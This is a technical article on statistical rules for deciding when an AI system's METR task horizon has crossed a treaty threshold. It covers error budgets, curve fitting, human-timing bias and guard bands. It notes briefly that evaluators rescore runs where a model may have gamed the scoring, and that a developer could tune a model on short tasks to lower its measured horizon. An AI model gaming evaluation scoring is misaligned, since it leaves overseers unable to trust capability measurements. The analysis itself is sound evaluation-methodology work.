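# Statistical decision rules for declaring that an AI task-horizon threshold has been crossed

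## What a task-horizon estimate is and what crossing a threshold would mean

An AI system's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the system should succeed at a stated rate. This rate is 50% unless otherwise stated, so a system with a task horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The longest task horizon in the paper was around 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3, compared with two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019.

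Task horizons appeal to people drafting limits on AI development because they are measured in human working time, which diplomats can understand more easily than a score such as 62% on a coding benchmark. Suppose an international agreement halts frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable new models, once an AI system can do tasks that take a skilled human a stated number of hours, the threshold T. Some body has to decide when a system has reached T, using a measurement that can easily be off by a factor of two. A statistical decision rule is a procedure, fixed before the results come in, for turning that measurement into a ruling.

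### From timed attempts to a number of hours

METR starts from a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks. The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes a person about eight hours. A computer can score every task without a human judge.

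METR first hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and timed them on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean suits quantities that vary by multiples; for one hour and four hours, it is two hours. METR had no human timings for 21 tasks in the first suite, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

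Evaluators then run the AI system on the same tasks, using a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. The model attempted each task about eight times in the 2025 paper and six times in METR's later practice. Evaluators score each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also check runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring and rescore them where needed.

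The last step fits a curve to the passes and fails. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure, plotted against the logarithm of task length. In a form equivalent to the one in the paper:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/\hat{H})^{\beta}}$$

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes humans time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the Ĥ and β that best match the results. The estimated task horizon is Ĥ, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

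METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a task horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Predicting the model's success rate at other task lengths also requires β. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% task horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. If GPT-5 has that slope, the formula predicts success on 80% of attempts at tasks of about 27 minutes, 67% at one-hour tasks and 25% at eight-hour tasks.

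The 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which a system's results vary widely. METR reports that GPT-5 passed every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system with a two-hour task horizon therefore reliably completes some two-hour tasks and consistently fails others. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system runs. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

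### The interval and the log error

A different set of similar tasks would have given a different estimate. To find out how different it might be, METR uses a bootstrap, a method that treats the existing data as a stand-in for the wider population and draws new samples from it. For each new sample, METR first draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, so some families drop out and others appear more than once. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task, in the same way. It refits the curve to the new sample and records the task horizon, repeating the process 10,000 times. The published interval is the range containing the middle 95% of those horizons.

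The bootstrap resamples at separate levels because the data points are not independent. Tasks in the same family resemble each other, and six attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of six different tasks. A bootstrap that pooled all attempts and resampled them as if they were independent would produce an interval that is far too narrow.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value about 95 times in 100 if repeated many times with fresh tasks. People often misread this slightly, as a 95% chance that a particular interval contains the true value, but that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test. The endpoints can also vary slightly. For the same model on the same tasks, METR has reported an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes in one table and 104 to 1,285 in another. The six-minute difference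 at the lower end would matter only if an agreement depended on it.

Errors in task horizons work by multiplication: an estimate is more naturally "off by a factor of two" than "off by three hours". So it is convenient to work with the natural logarithm of the estimate, in which factors turn into sums. The log error, σ, is the standard error of that logarithm. If the interval reaches a factor f in each direction, then

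$$\sigma = \frac{\ln f}{1.96}$$

because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. An interval that runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate has σ = 0.693/1.96, or about 0.35. Real intervals are usually lopsided, with more room above than below, and then each end gives its own value.

### Published estimates

Early in 2026 METR moved to a second suite of 228 tasks, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the first. The table gives estimates from both suites. METR published the figures for o3, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a member of METR's staff. The last row is METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The two right-hand columns give σ as calculated from each end of the interval.

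| Model | Task suite | Estimate | Interval | σ, lower end | σ, upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | second | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | second | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | first | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | second | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 0.32 | 0.42 |
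| Claude Opus 4.6 | second | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | second | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The uncertainty grows toward the bottom of the table, mostly at the upper end of the interval. Fitting the curve precisely requires failures, and when a model passes nearly every task, only a handful of long tasks distinguish a task horizon of 12 hours from one of 60. Adding long tasks helps. Between the two rows for Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the problem returned one model generation later. Cotra described the suite as nearly saturated and declined to take the 12 hours literally, partly because the lengths of the longest tasks were more often guessed than measured. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

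When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The last row therefore lists the horizon as "at least" 16 hours, which creates a separate difficulty for anyone deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. The log errors in that row are also rough, because 16 hours is a lower bound and not a central estimate.

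The intervals mainly capture chance variation in which tasks and attempts were sampled. Among other things, they leave out uncertainty in the human times, as ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. They also leave out the possibility that difficulty rises unevenly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that it does for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

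METR published its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that draws on coverage by The Information, reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about one working week, or roughly 40 hours. The updated suite addresses the original's 16-hour ceiling by including much longer tasks, but it has the drawback that most of its human completion times are estimates.

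The same report puts the current doubling time of the longest task horizon among released models at about 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Earlier estimates varied with the period and the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. On the second suite, METR found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Doubling times convert errors in a task-horizon estimate into calendar time, which is what would matter to a treaty body. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, an estimate that is too low by a factor of two is 3.6 months behind. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the lower end, and the longest task horizon takes about 13 months to grow by that factor at the current pace.

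### What a crossing is

The estimate can differ from the true horizon, H, which is the value that unlimited testing on the defined kind of task would give. The threshold T has been crossed if H is at or above T, regardless of what anyone announces, so a ruling on whether it has been crossed can be right or wrong.

The definition needs the phrase "the defined kind of task" because a model can be above the threshold on one kind of task and below it on another. Suppose an agreement had set T at three hours without specifying the kind of task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 18 minutes on its first suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on its second. Part of that gap is noise, and each estimate lies inside the other's interval. But METR thinks the new tasks likely came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, GPT-5 had two true horizons, one for each kind of task, and nobody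 could determine whether it had crossed three hours without first specifying which kind was meant.

Moving further from METR's tasks makes a much larger difference. Those tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. METR expects task horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Faisal's report cites a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on their own work. He calculated real-world task horizons, at an 80% success rate, of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times higher. This is one person's reanalysis, and the OpenAI figure includes an adjustment, but a gap of that size would be much wider than any interval in the table.

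A task's measured length also depends on which humans are timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of METR's own programming issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the people who maintained the code. AI performance fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little context. If an agreement defined task length by the time "a skilled human" needs, without specifying how familiar that person is with the work, the parties would have room to disagree about the length by a factor of ten.

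Whether a model has crossed a threshold also depends on the success rate required. Kwa and colleagues measured a fourfold to sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of two or three hours at 80%. Someone worried about AI systems that can be trusted to run a whole research programme unattended might want the stricter rate, while a laxer one might suit a concern about systems that can try a thousand times and need to succeed only once. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

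These non-statistical choices have to be settled first because they define H, the value against which an estimate's error is measured.

### Existing triggers

No known treaty, statute or published draft agreement uses a task horizon in hours as its trigger. Company policies come closest. Kwa and colleagues note that many frontier developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measurements of specific capabilities. Detailed drafts for an international halt have taken a different approach. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours stopping the race to superintelligence, published a draft that sets its limits in computing power.

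A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Nobody can measure a task horizon until the model exists. A limit on computation can therefore forbid a training run in advance, while a task-horizon trigger can only halt what comes after the model that set it off. But computation is only a stand-in for what worries the parties, and a poor one if developers learn to get more ability out of the same amount. A task horizon is a much closer measure of what worries them, but it is measured with error, so a trigger based on it needs a decision rule.

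### The two ways to be wrong

The body that applies the agreement knows the threshold T but not the true horizon H, so it must rule "crossed" or "not crossed" from the estimate Ĥ and its interval.

Suppose the threshold T is eight hours and the latest model, Opus 4.6, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The true horizon H could plausibly be six hours or 12. If H is six and the body rules that the threshold has been crossed, it raises a false alarm and halts training that the agreement allowed. If H is 12 and the body rules that the threshold has not been crossed, it misses a crossing, and training continues past the point at which the parties had agreed to stop.

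How often false alarms and missed crossings would happen depends on σ. The simplest rule declares a crossing whenever the estimate is at least eight hours. If estimates are normally distributed around the true horizon on the log scale, and the interval reaches a factor of two each way, this rule would give a false alarm about 21% of the time for a model whose true horizon is six hours. It would miss the crossing about 13% of the time for a model whose true horizon is 12 hours. If the interval instead reaches a factor of 3.5 each way, about the average reach of the Opus 4.6 interval, these rates rise to 33% and 26%.

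The body can lower one of these numbers by adding a margin, known in metrology (the study of measurement) as a guard band. The margin is a factor by which the estimate must exceed T before the body declares a crossing, or by which it may fall short of T and still count. Requiring an estimate of at least 12 hours instead of eight would make false alarms rarer and missed crossings more common. Accepting estimates somewhat below eight hours would do the opposite. Lowering both numbers requires better evidence, because changing the margin lowers one only by raising the other.

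The body will normally test again after missing a crossing, so the seriousness of a miss also depends on the detection delay, the time between the true crossing and the ruling that recognises it. Some delay is unavoidable even with perfect statistics. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it does not evaluate every model. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models with no estimate. A treaty body could presumably insist on access and pay for more staff, but it would still face a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the longest task horizon is about three times the threshold half a year after the crossing.

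## How uncertain the estimates are once every source of error is counted

The log errors calculated so far come from METR's published intervals, which omit some errors that a treaty body would also have to account for. Engineers do this with an error budget, a list of every known source of error in a measurement and its size.

Most of the entries come from Alexander Barry's analysis of how much METR's estimates depend on modelling choices, which METR published in March 2026. Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest task horizon and so the estimate least constrained by data. The other entries come from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human times, published on 29 November 2026.

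| Source of error | In the published interval? | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes | Often a factor of 2 each way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | No | Alternatives lower recent estimates by up to 35% |
| Counting tasks that are public | No | Removing them lowers Opus 4.6 by 40% and changes most models by 5–10% |
| Scatter in human times: effect on the interval | No | Interval 14% wider |
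| Scatter in human times: effect on the estimate | No | Correcting for it might lower Opus 4.6 by 25–40% |
| Ignoring failed human attempts | No | Including them raises horizons by 28–47% |
| Timing unrepresentative people | No | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and Barry's alternatives generally left the estimates inside the published intervals. This is less reassuring for a treaty body than for a scientist, because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that an estimate can move from well above an eight-hour threshold to well below it without leaving the interval. Most of Barry's alternatives also lowered recent estimates.

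### The shape of the curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code contained a mistake that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. When scoring how well each possible curve matched the results, the code subtracted a penalty that grew with β². This technique, called regularization, is meant to keep a curve from following noise too closely, but it had no good justification here. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its 50% point lies near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. With a threshold of 13 hours, a body that ruled in February would have declared a crossing and had to withdraw it in March, although nobody had retested the model.

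The slope also depends on tasks far too short to matter to any agreement. Barry took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its estimated horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. A logistic curve steep enough to match the results on long tasks predicts almost certain success on very short ones. If a model passes only 90% of the tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9%, a shallower curve fits much better. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end, so the shallower fit gives a longer estimated horizon. With a threshold of ten hours, a developer could bring a model back under the limit by making it more reliable on short tasks.

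Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Several dropped the formula and smoothed the observed success rates. For Opus 4.6, results from the reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

To compare the methods, Barry left out one task family, fitted each curve to the rest, predicted the results on the missing family, and repeated this for every family. The most accurate method was a logistic curve with the same slope (β) for all models, whereas METR's published formula has a separate slope for each. METR's figures imply that the single-slope curve puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 would therefore cross a ten-hour threshold under the published formula but not under the curve that predicts best.

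An agreement that used the 80% horizon would have more trouble than one that used the 50% horizon. The logistic curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit its top and bottom separately. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the measure's limits that a model that improves on tasks it passes 20% of the time can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The phrase "succeeds 80% of the time" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to the average success rate across all tasks of that length, which a few very hard tasks pull down. Jonas Moss draws this distinction in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), whose full title adds that the 80% horizons are "an order of magnitude off". A practical reason to prefer the 50% rate is that the two readings coincide there if difficulty is spread evenly above and below the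 average.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their simpler model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\ln t)$$

where α reflects the ability of the system and f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's formula f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. All the systems share one f.

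The fuller model comes from item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. It gives every task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and lets the tasks in one family be harder or easier as a group. It also allows for correlation between a system's attempts at the same task. In METR's data, all of a system's attempts at a given task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

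Both models predicted task families left out of the fit better than the single-slope logistic curve did, on all twelve measures. The spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Allowing for this flat stretch substantially changed the estimates for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates lie outside METR's original intervals. The published intervals can therefore miss error caused by assuming the wrong curve shape. This problem affects GPT-4-era systems rather than the strongest ones, for which the different curves nearly coincide.

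Suppose an agreement had set its threshold at ten minutes. A system's horizon is the task length at which βf(ln H) equals α, so a small error δ in the estimate of α shifts the logarithm of the horizon by about

$$\frac{\delta}{\beta f'(\ln H)}$$

where f′ is the steepness of f. If f were one-fifth as steep at ten minutes as elsewhere, the log error would be five times as large there, and an interval that would otherwise reach a factor of 1.5 each way would reach a factor of 7.6. A few extra passes could reverse the ruling. The ruling would not mean much either, because on Nguyen and Fithian's curves a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differ relatively little in their chance of success at any task length.

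The added uncertainty matters less in calendar time. If ability rises steadily, horizons grow five times as fast on the flat part of the curve, so an estimate that is five times as uncertain in hours is no more uncertain in weeks. But a margin stated as a multiple of T protects less well against false alarms there. In this example, for a model just below the threshold, a rule that declares a crossing only when the estimate reaches 1.5 times T gives a false alarm 2.5% of the time on the steep part of the curve and 35% of the time on the flat part.

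Nobody would now choose a threshold of ten minutes, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between difficulty and human time could flatten again for tasks longer than those in the suite, and that checks on a straight-line model would not reveal this. Before agreeing on a threshold of 100 hours, the parties would want to see difficulty plotted against human time for tasks both shorter and longer than that.

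### Which tasks count

About 15% of the tasks in METR's second suite are public, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Barry recalculated every estimate from the private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10% in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost the entire drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0 and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86 and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the suite's public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

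If so, the published interval already includes much of this error, because the bootstrap also drops task families at random, and adding that part to the error budget would count it twice. Whether to include public tasks is still a choice, and at an eight-hour threshold it determines whether Opus 4.6 is declared to have crossed.

### Errors in the human times

METR's formula treats each task's length as exactly known. Barry estimated how wrong the lengths are by comparing different people's times on the same task, and researchers' estimates with later timings. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These spreads correspond to standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.05 on the log scale. Averaging n timings of a task divides the 0.78 by √n.

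This scatter makes the estimate only modestly less precise, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If 30 tasks had equal influence on the position of the curve, an error of 0.78 in each would contribute 0.78/√30, or about 0.14, to the log error of the horizon. When ErnestScribbler accounted for all of this uncertainty, including for tasks with few timings and tasks that no human completed, the intervals for task horizons widened by 14%.

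Scatter in the task-length estimates also distorts the horizon estimate. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones with overstated lengths, so a model that passes a "20-hour" task may have done something that takes ten. One of two corrections Barry tried, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

The other correction is SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). Barry added noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve to 200 altered datasets at each noise level, and measured how the horizon changed as the noise grew. Extending that trend back to zero noise cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The result is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%, and METR could not rule out any correction between 0 and 60% for the most capable models.

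Barry then applied the noise correction to the private tasks alone. Across four versions of the curve, the estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. The lower end of its published interval is 5.3 hours, or about 5 hours 18 minutes. A few defensible choices that all lower the best estimate are enough to move it to the edge of the interval.

How much correction the estimates need depends on the kind of error. In classical error, measurements scatter around the true value, as one person's time scatters around the typical time. Berkson error occurs when the true values scatter around the recorded one, as when a researcher writes down "eight hours" for a batch of tasks whose real lengths range from four to sixteen. In a worked example from *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which uses METR's data to estimate a different quantity, classical error of about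 the size Barry measured inflated the result by 5.8 to 10.9%, while Berkson error left it unchanged.

Barry's SIMEX correction assumes that all the noise is classical. Berkson error would flatten the success curve but leave its 50% point roughly in place, so the correction is too large if the errors in researchers' guesses are of the Berkson type. The type of error matters most for the strongest models, because so few of the longest tasks have human timings.

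Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful attempts, so someone who gives up after ten hours has no effect on the task's recorded length. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises task horizons by 28 to 47%. Barry listed this adjustment among the reasonable changes the March analysis had not attempted.

The largest source of error estimated in the reanalysis is the speed of the people METR timed. If they were all slower than the "skilled human" an agreement refers to, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every task length and horizon would be 2.3 times too high. If they were faster by the same amount, horizons would be too low by that factor. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert needs, because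 its contractors lack context. ErnestScribbler also suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are, but could not test this without more data from METR.

### Random error and bias

Random errors come out differently each time someone repeats a measurement with new tasks and new people. If they are independent, their squares add on the log scale:

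$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{tasks}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{times}}^2 + \dots$$

Large errors therefore contribute most of the total uncertainty. If scatter in the human times makes a factor-of-two interval 14% wider on the log scale, σ rises from 0.35 to 0.40 and the interval widens to a factor of 2.2. The scatter alone has a σ of about 0.19, more than half the original error, but it adds only 0.05 to the total.

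A bias moves the estimate in the same direction every time. With b for the bias and e for the random error,

$$\ln \hat{H} = \ln H + b + e$$

Adding more tasks of the same kind shrinks e but does not change b. Resampling the results cannot reveal b, because every resample contains the same b.

An upward bias in the estimates has the same effect as a hidden margin in favour of halting. In the earlier example, the threshold was eight hours, the model's true horizon was six hours, and the simplest rule gave a false alarm 21% of the time when the interval reached a factor of two each way. If noise in the human times inflates every estimate, and the right correction is a 30% cut, which is within Barry's range for Opus 4.6, the false alarm rate rises to 58%. Treating the bias as one more random error of the same size would give 28%. For a model whose true horizon is 12 hours, the bias cuts missed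 crossings from 13% to about 2%.

Correcting for a bias requires knowing its size, and most of the sizes in the budget are rough. The biases also partly offset each other. If the effects of noise and failed attempts multiply and both apply to Opus 4.6, combining the 25–40% cut for noise with the 28–47% rise for failed attempts gives anything from a 23% cut to a 10% rise, but nobody has shown that they do. When a cautious body knows only the largest plausible bias, it extends the interval by the full amount. A possible bias of a factor of 1.4 either way and a random error of a factor of 2 either way give a worst case of a factor of 2.8. Treating both as random and adding the squares of their logarithms would give a factor of only 2.2.

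An agreement can remove some biases by definition. If it defines a task's length as the time contractors new to the code would need, the fact that the code's maintainers work faster is no longer a source of error. It can do the same by specifying the kind of task. The gaps Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) are between METR's kind of task and real work, so they matter more for what H should mean than for how accurately anyone has measured it.

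The size of the distortion from noisy human times depends on how testers obtained the times, so a definition does not correct for it. The log error is about 0.45 for a task with three timings and about 1.05 for a task with only a researcher's estimate. If a new suite relies more on estimates, reported horizons could rise even though the models have not changed.

### What to fix in advance

Opus 4.6 is above an eight-hour threshold on METR's published analysis and on the single-slope curve. It is below the threshold if the body excludes public tasks or applies the SIMEX correction to the published formula. All four analyses are defensible, so anyone allowed to choose among them after seeing the results can choose the ruling. Medical researchers guard against the same problem in clinical trials by preregistration, which means publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data.

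For a task-horizon threshold, the plan has to specify the task suite version and whether public tasks count. It also has to define who qualifies as a skilled human, how many people must attempt each task, how to treat failed attempts, and what length to assign to tasks nobody finishes. If it allows researchers' estimates of task length, it should limit how many tasks near the threshold rely on them. Other choices matter less. Barry found that dropping the shortest tasks, or removing the weights that reduce the influence of large task families, changed horizon estimates by less than 10%. But even a 10% change can decide a close case, so the plan should settle these choices early too.

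The plan also needs to specify the exact formula for the curve, the success rate, and any correction for noise. The single-slope curve has the best prediction record, but it has a drawback for a legal test. Because all the models share one β, adding a new model to the fit can change the estimates for the old ones, so a company's horizon could cross the threshold because a competitor released a new model. Fixing β in advance from a named set of models would prevent this.

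Testing also involves judgement. METR chooses each model's scaffold using a small, separate set of tasks, which keeps that choice independent of the main results. Decisions about rescoring suspect runs are harder to keep independent. A handful of passes on long tasks can change the estimated horizon by hours, so reviewers should decide how to score suspect runs before anyone fits the curve.

A fixed plan can also lock in a mistake. If the parties to an agreement had adopted METR's code in February 2026, they would also have adopted its regularization penalty. They could reduce that risk by publishing the code and running it on simulated results from hypothetical models with known horizons, which would reveal a penalty that makes strong models look stronger. The plan should also specify how the body corrects errors found later and whether a correction reopens past rulings.

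## Three rules for a single estimate: best estimate, lower end, upper end

With an analysis plan in place, an evaluation yields one estimate, Ĥ, and one interval, and the body has to compare them with the threshold T. There are three natural ways to do this:

- The best-estimate rule declares a crossing when Ĥ is at or above T.
- The lower-end rule declares a crossing when the lower end of the interval is at or above T.
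- The upper-end rule declares a crossing when the upper end of the interval is at or above T.

Under the best-estimate rule, Claude Opus 4.6 has crossed any threshold up to 12 hours. The limit is 5.3 hours under the lower-end rule and 66 hours under the upper-end rule, so the rules give different results for thresholds between 5.3 and 66 hours.

The three rules differ in how sure the body must be of a crossing before it halts training. If it knew little about the model before the test, a best estimate equal to T means that the true horizon H is about as likely to be above T as below it. The probability of a crossing is about 97.5% when the lower end equals T and about 2.5% when the upper end does. Under the lower-end rule, the body therefore halts training only when it is nearly certain of a crossing, while under the upper-end rule it halts training unless it is nearly certain that there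 has been none. The 97.5% and 2.5% figures come from the custom of publishing 95% intervals. The body could just as well require an 80% probability of a crossing, and it should choose the figure by weighing the harm of false alarms against that of missed crossings.

### The same rules in metrology

People who inspect scales, machine parts and waste water have the same problem. The international guide to it is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that harmonises national rules on measuring instruments. A joint committee of eight international organisations wrote the guide, which metrologists call JCGM 106.

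The guide distinguishes a limit on the true value from a limit on the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band, or margin. An AI system "conforms" while H is below T, so a ruling of "not crossed" corresponds to accepting an item and a ruling of "crossed" to rejecting it. If the interval reaches a factor f each way, the three rules correspond to these terms:

| Rule | Term in JCGM 106 | Lowest Ĥ that counts as a crossing |
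|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Simple acceptance, or shared risk | T |
| Lower end | Guarded rejection | f × T |
| Upper end | Guarded acceptance | T / f |

Under simple acceptance, both sides agree to go by the measured value and share the consequences of mistakes. When that value is very close to the limit, the decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong, so they usually limit how uncertain the measurement may be. In one OIML example, inspectors judge an instrument by its measured error only if the uncertainty (about two standard errors) is at most a third of the largest error allowed.

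A treaty body could similarly use the best-estimate rule only when the interval extends no more than a factor of 1.5 either side of the estimate. For a model whose true horizon is three-quarters of T, this would cut the false alarm rate from 21% with factor-of-two intervals to 8%. For a model whose true horizon is one and a half times T, the rate of missed crossings would fall from 13% to 2.5%. But none of the estimates tabulated earlier would qualify, and the closest, o3's, has an interval that reaches a factor of about 1.65.

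Guarded rejection suits cases where an authority wants clear evidence before penalising anyone. The guide's example is a police radar with a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police need a reading of about 107 km/h. If the interval around a task-horizon estimate reaches a factor of two each way, the same certainty would require an estimate three times the threshold, or 24 hours for an eight-hour threshold.

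Guarded acceptance puts the margin on the other side of the limit. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking products against their specifications, uses this rule by default. A measured value must lie at least two standard errors inside the limit, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad item at or below 2.3%.

All these percentages assume that the tester has corrected for every significant bias it knows about. If it skipped the 30% cut that corrects the bias in the earlier example, then for a model just below the threshold, the lower-end rule would give a false alarm 17% of the time instead of 2.5%, and the best-estimate rule would give one 84% of the time instead of 50%.

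### The chance of declaring a crossing

How often each rule declares a crossing depends on how far H is from T. Suppose that ln Ĥ follows a normal distribution centred on ln H with standard error σ. Each rule declares a crossing when Ĥ ≥ mT, where the margin m is 1 for the best-estimate rule, f for the lower-end rule and 1/f for the upper-end rule. In logarithms, the condition is

$$\ln \hat{H} - \ln H \ge \ln m - \ln\frac{H}{T}$$

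The left side is the error in the estimate. Dividing both sides by σ turns it into a standard normal variable, so

$$P(\text{declare}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(H/T) - \ln m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Because ln f = 1.96σ, the formula becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(H/T)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(H/T)}{\sigma} - 1.96\right), \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(H/T)}{\sigma} + 1.96\right)$$

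for the best-estimate, lower-end and upper-end rules respectively.

From here on, the example uses an interval that extends a factor of two in each direction, which gives σ ≈ 0.354. The table shows the chance that one test leads to a declared crossing. The second column converts the ratio to hours for an eight-hour threshold.

| H/T | H if T is 8 hours | Lower-end rule | Best-estimate rule | Upper-end rule |
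|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 h | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 h | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6 h | 0.3% | 21% | 87% |
| 1 | 8 h | 2.5% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 1.5 | 12 h | 21% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 16 h | 50% | 97.5% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 24 h | 87% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3.6 | 29 h | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

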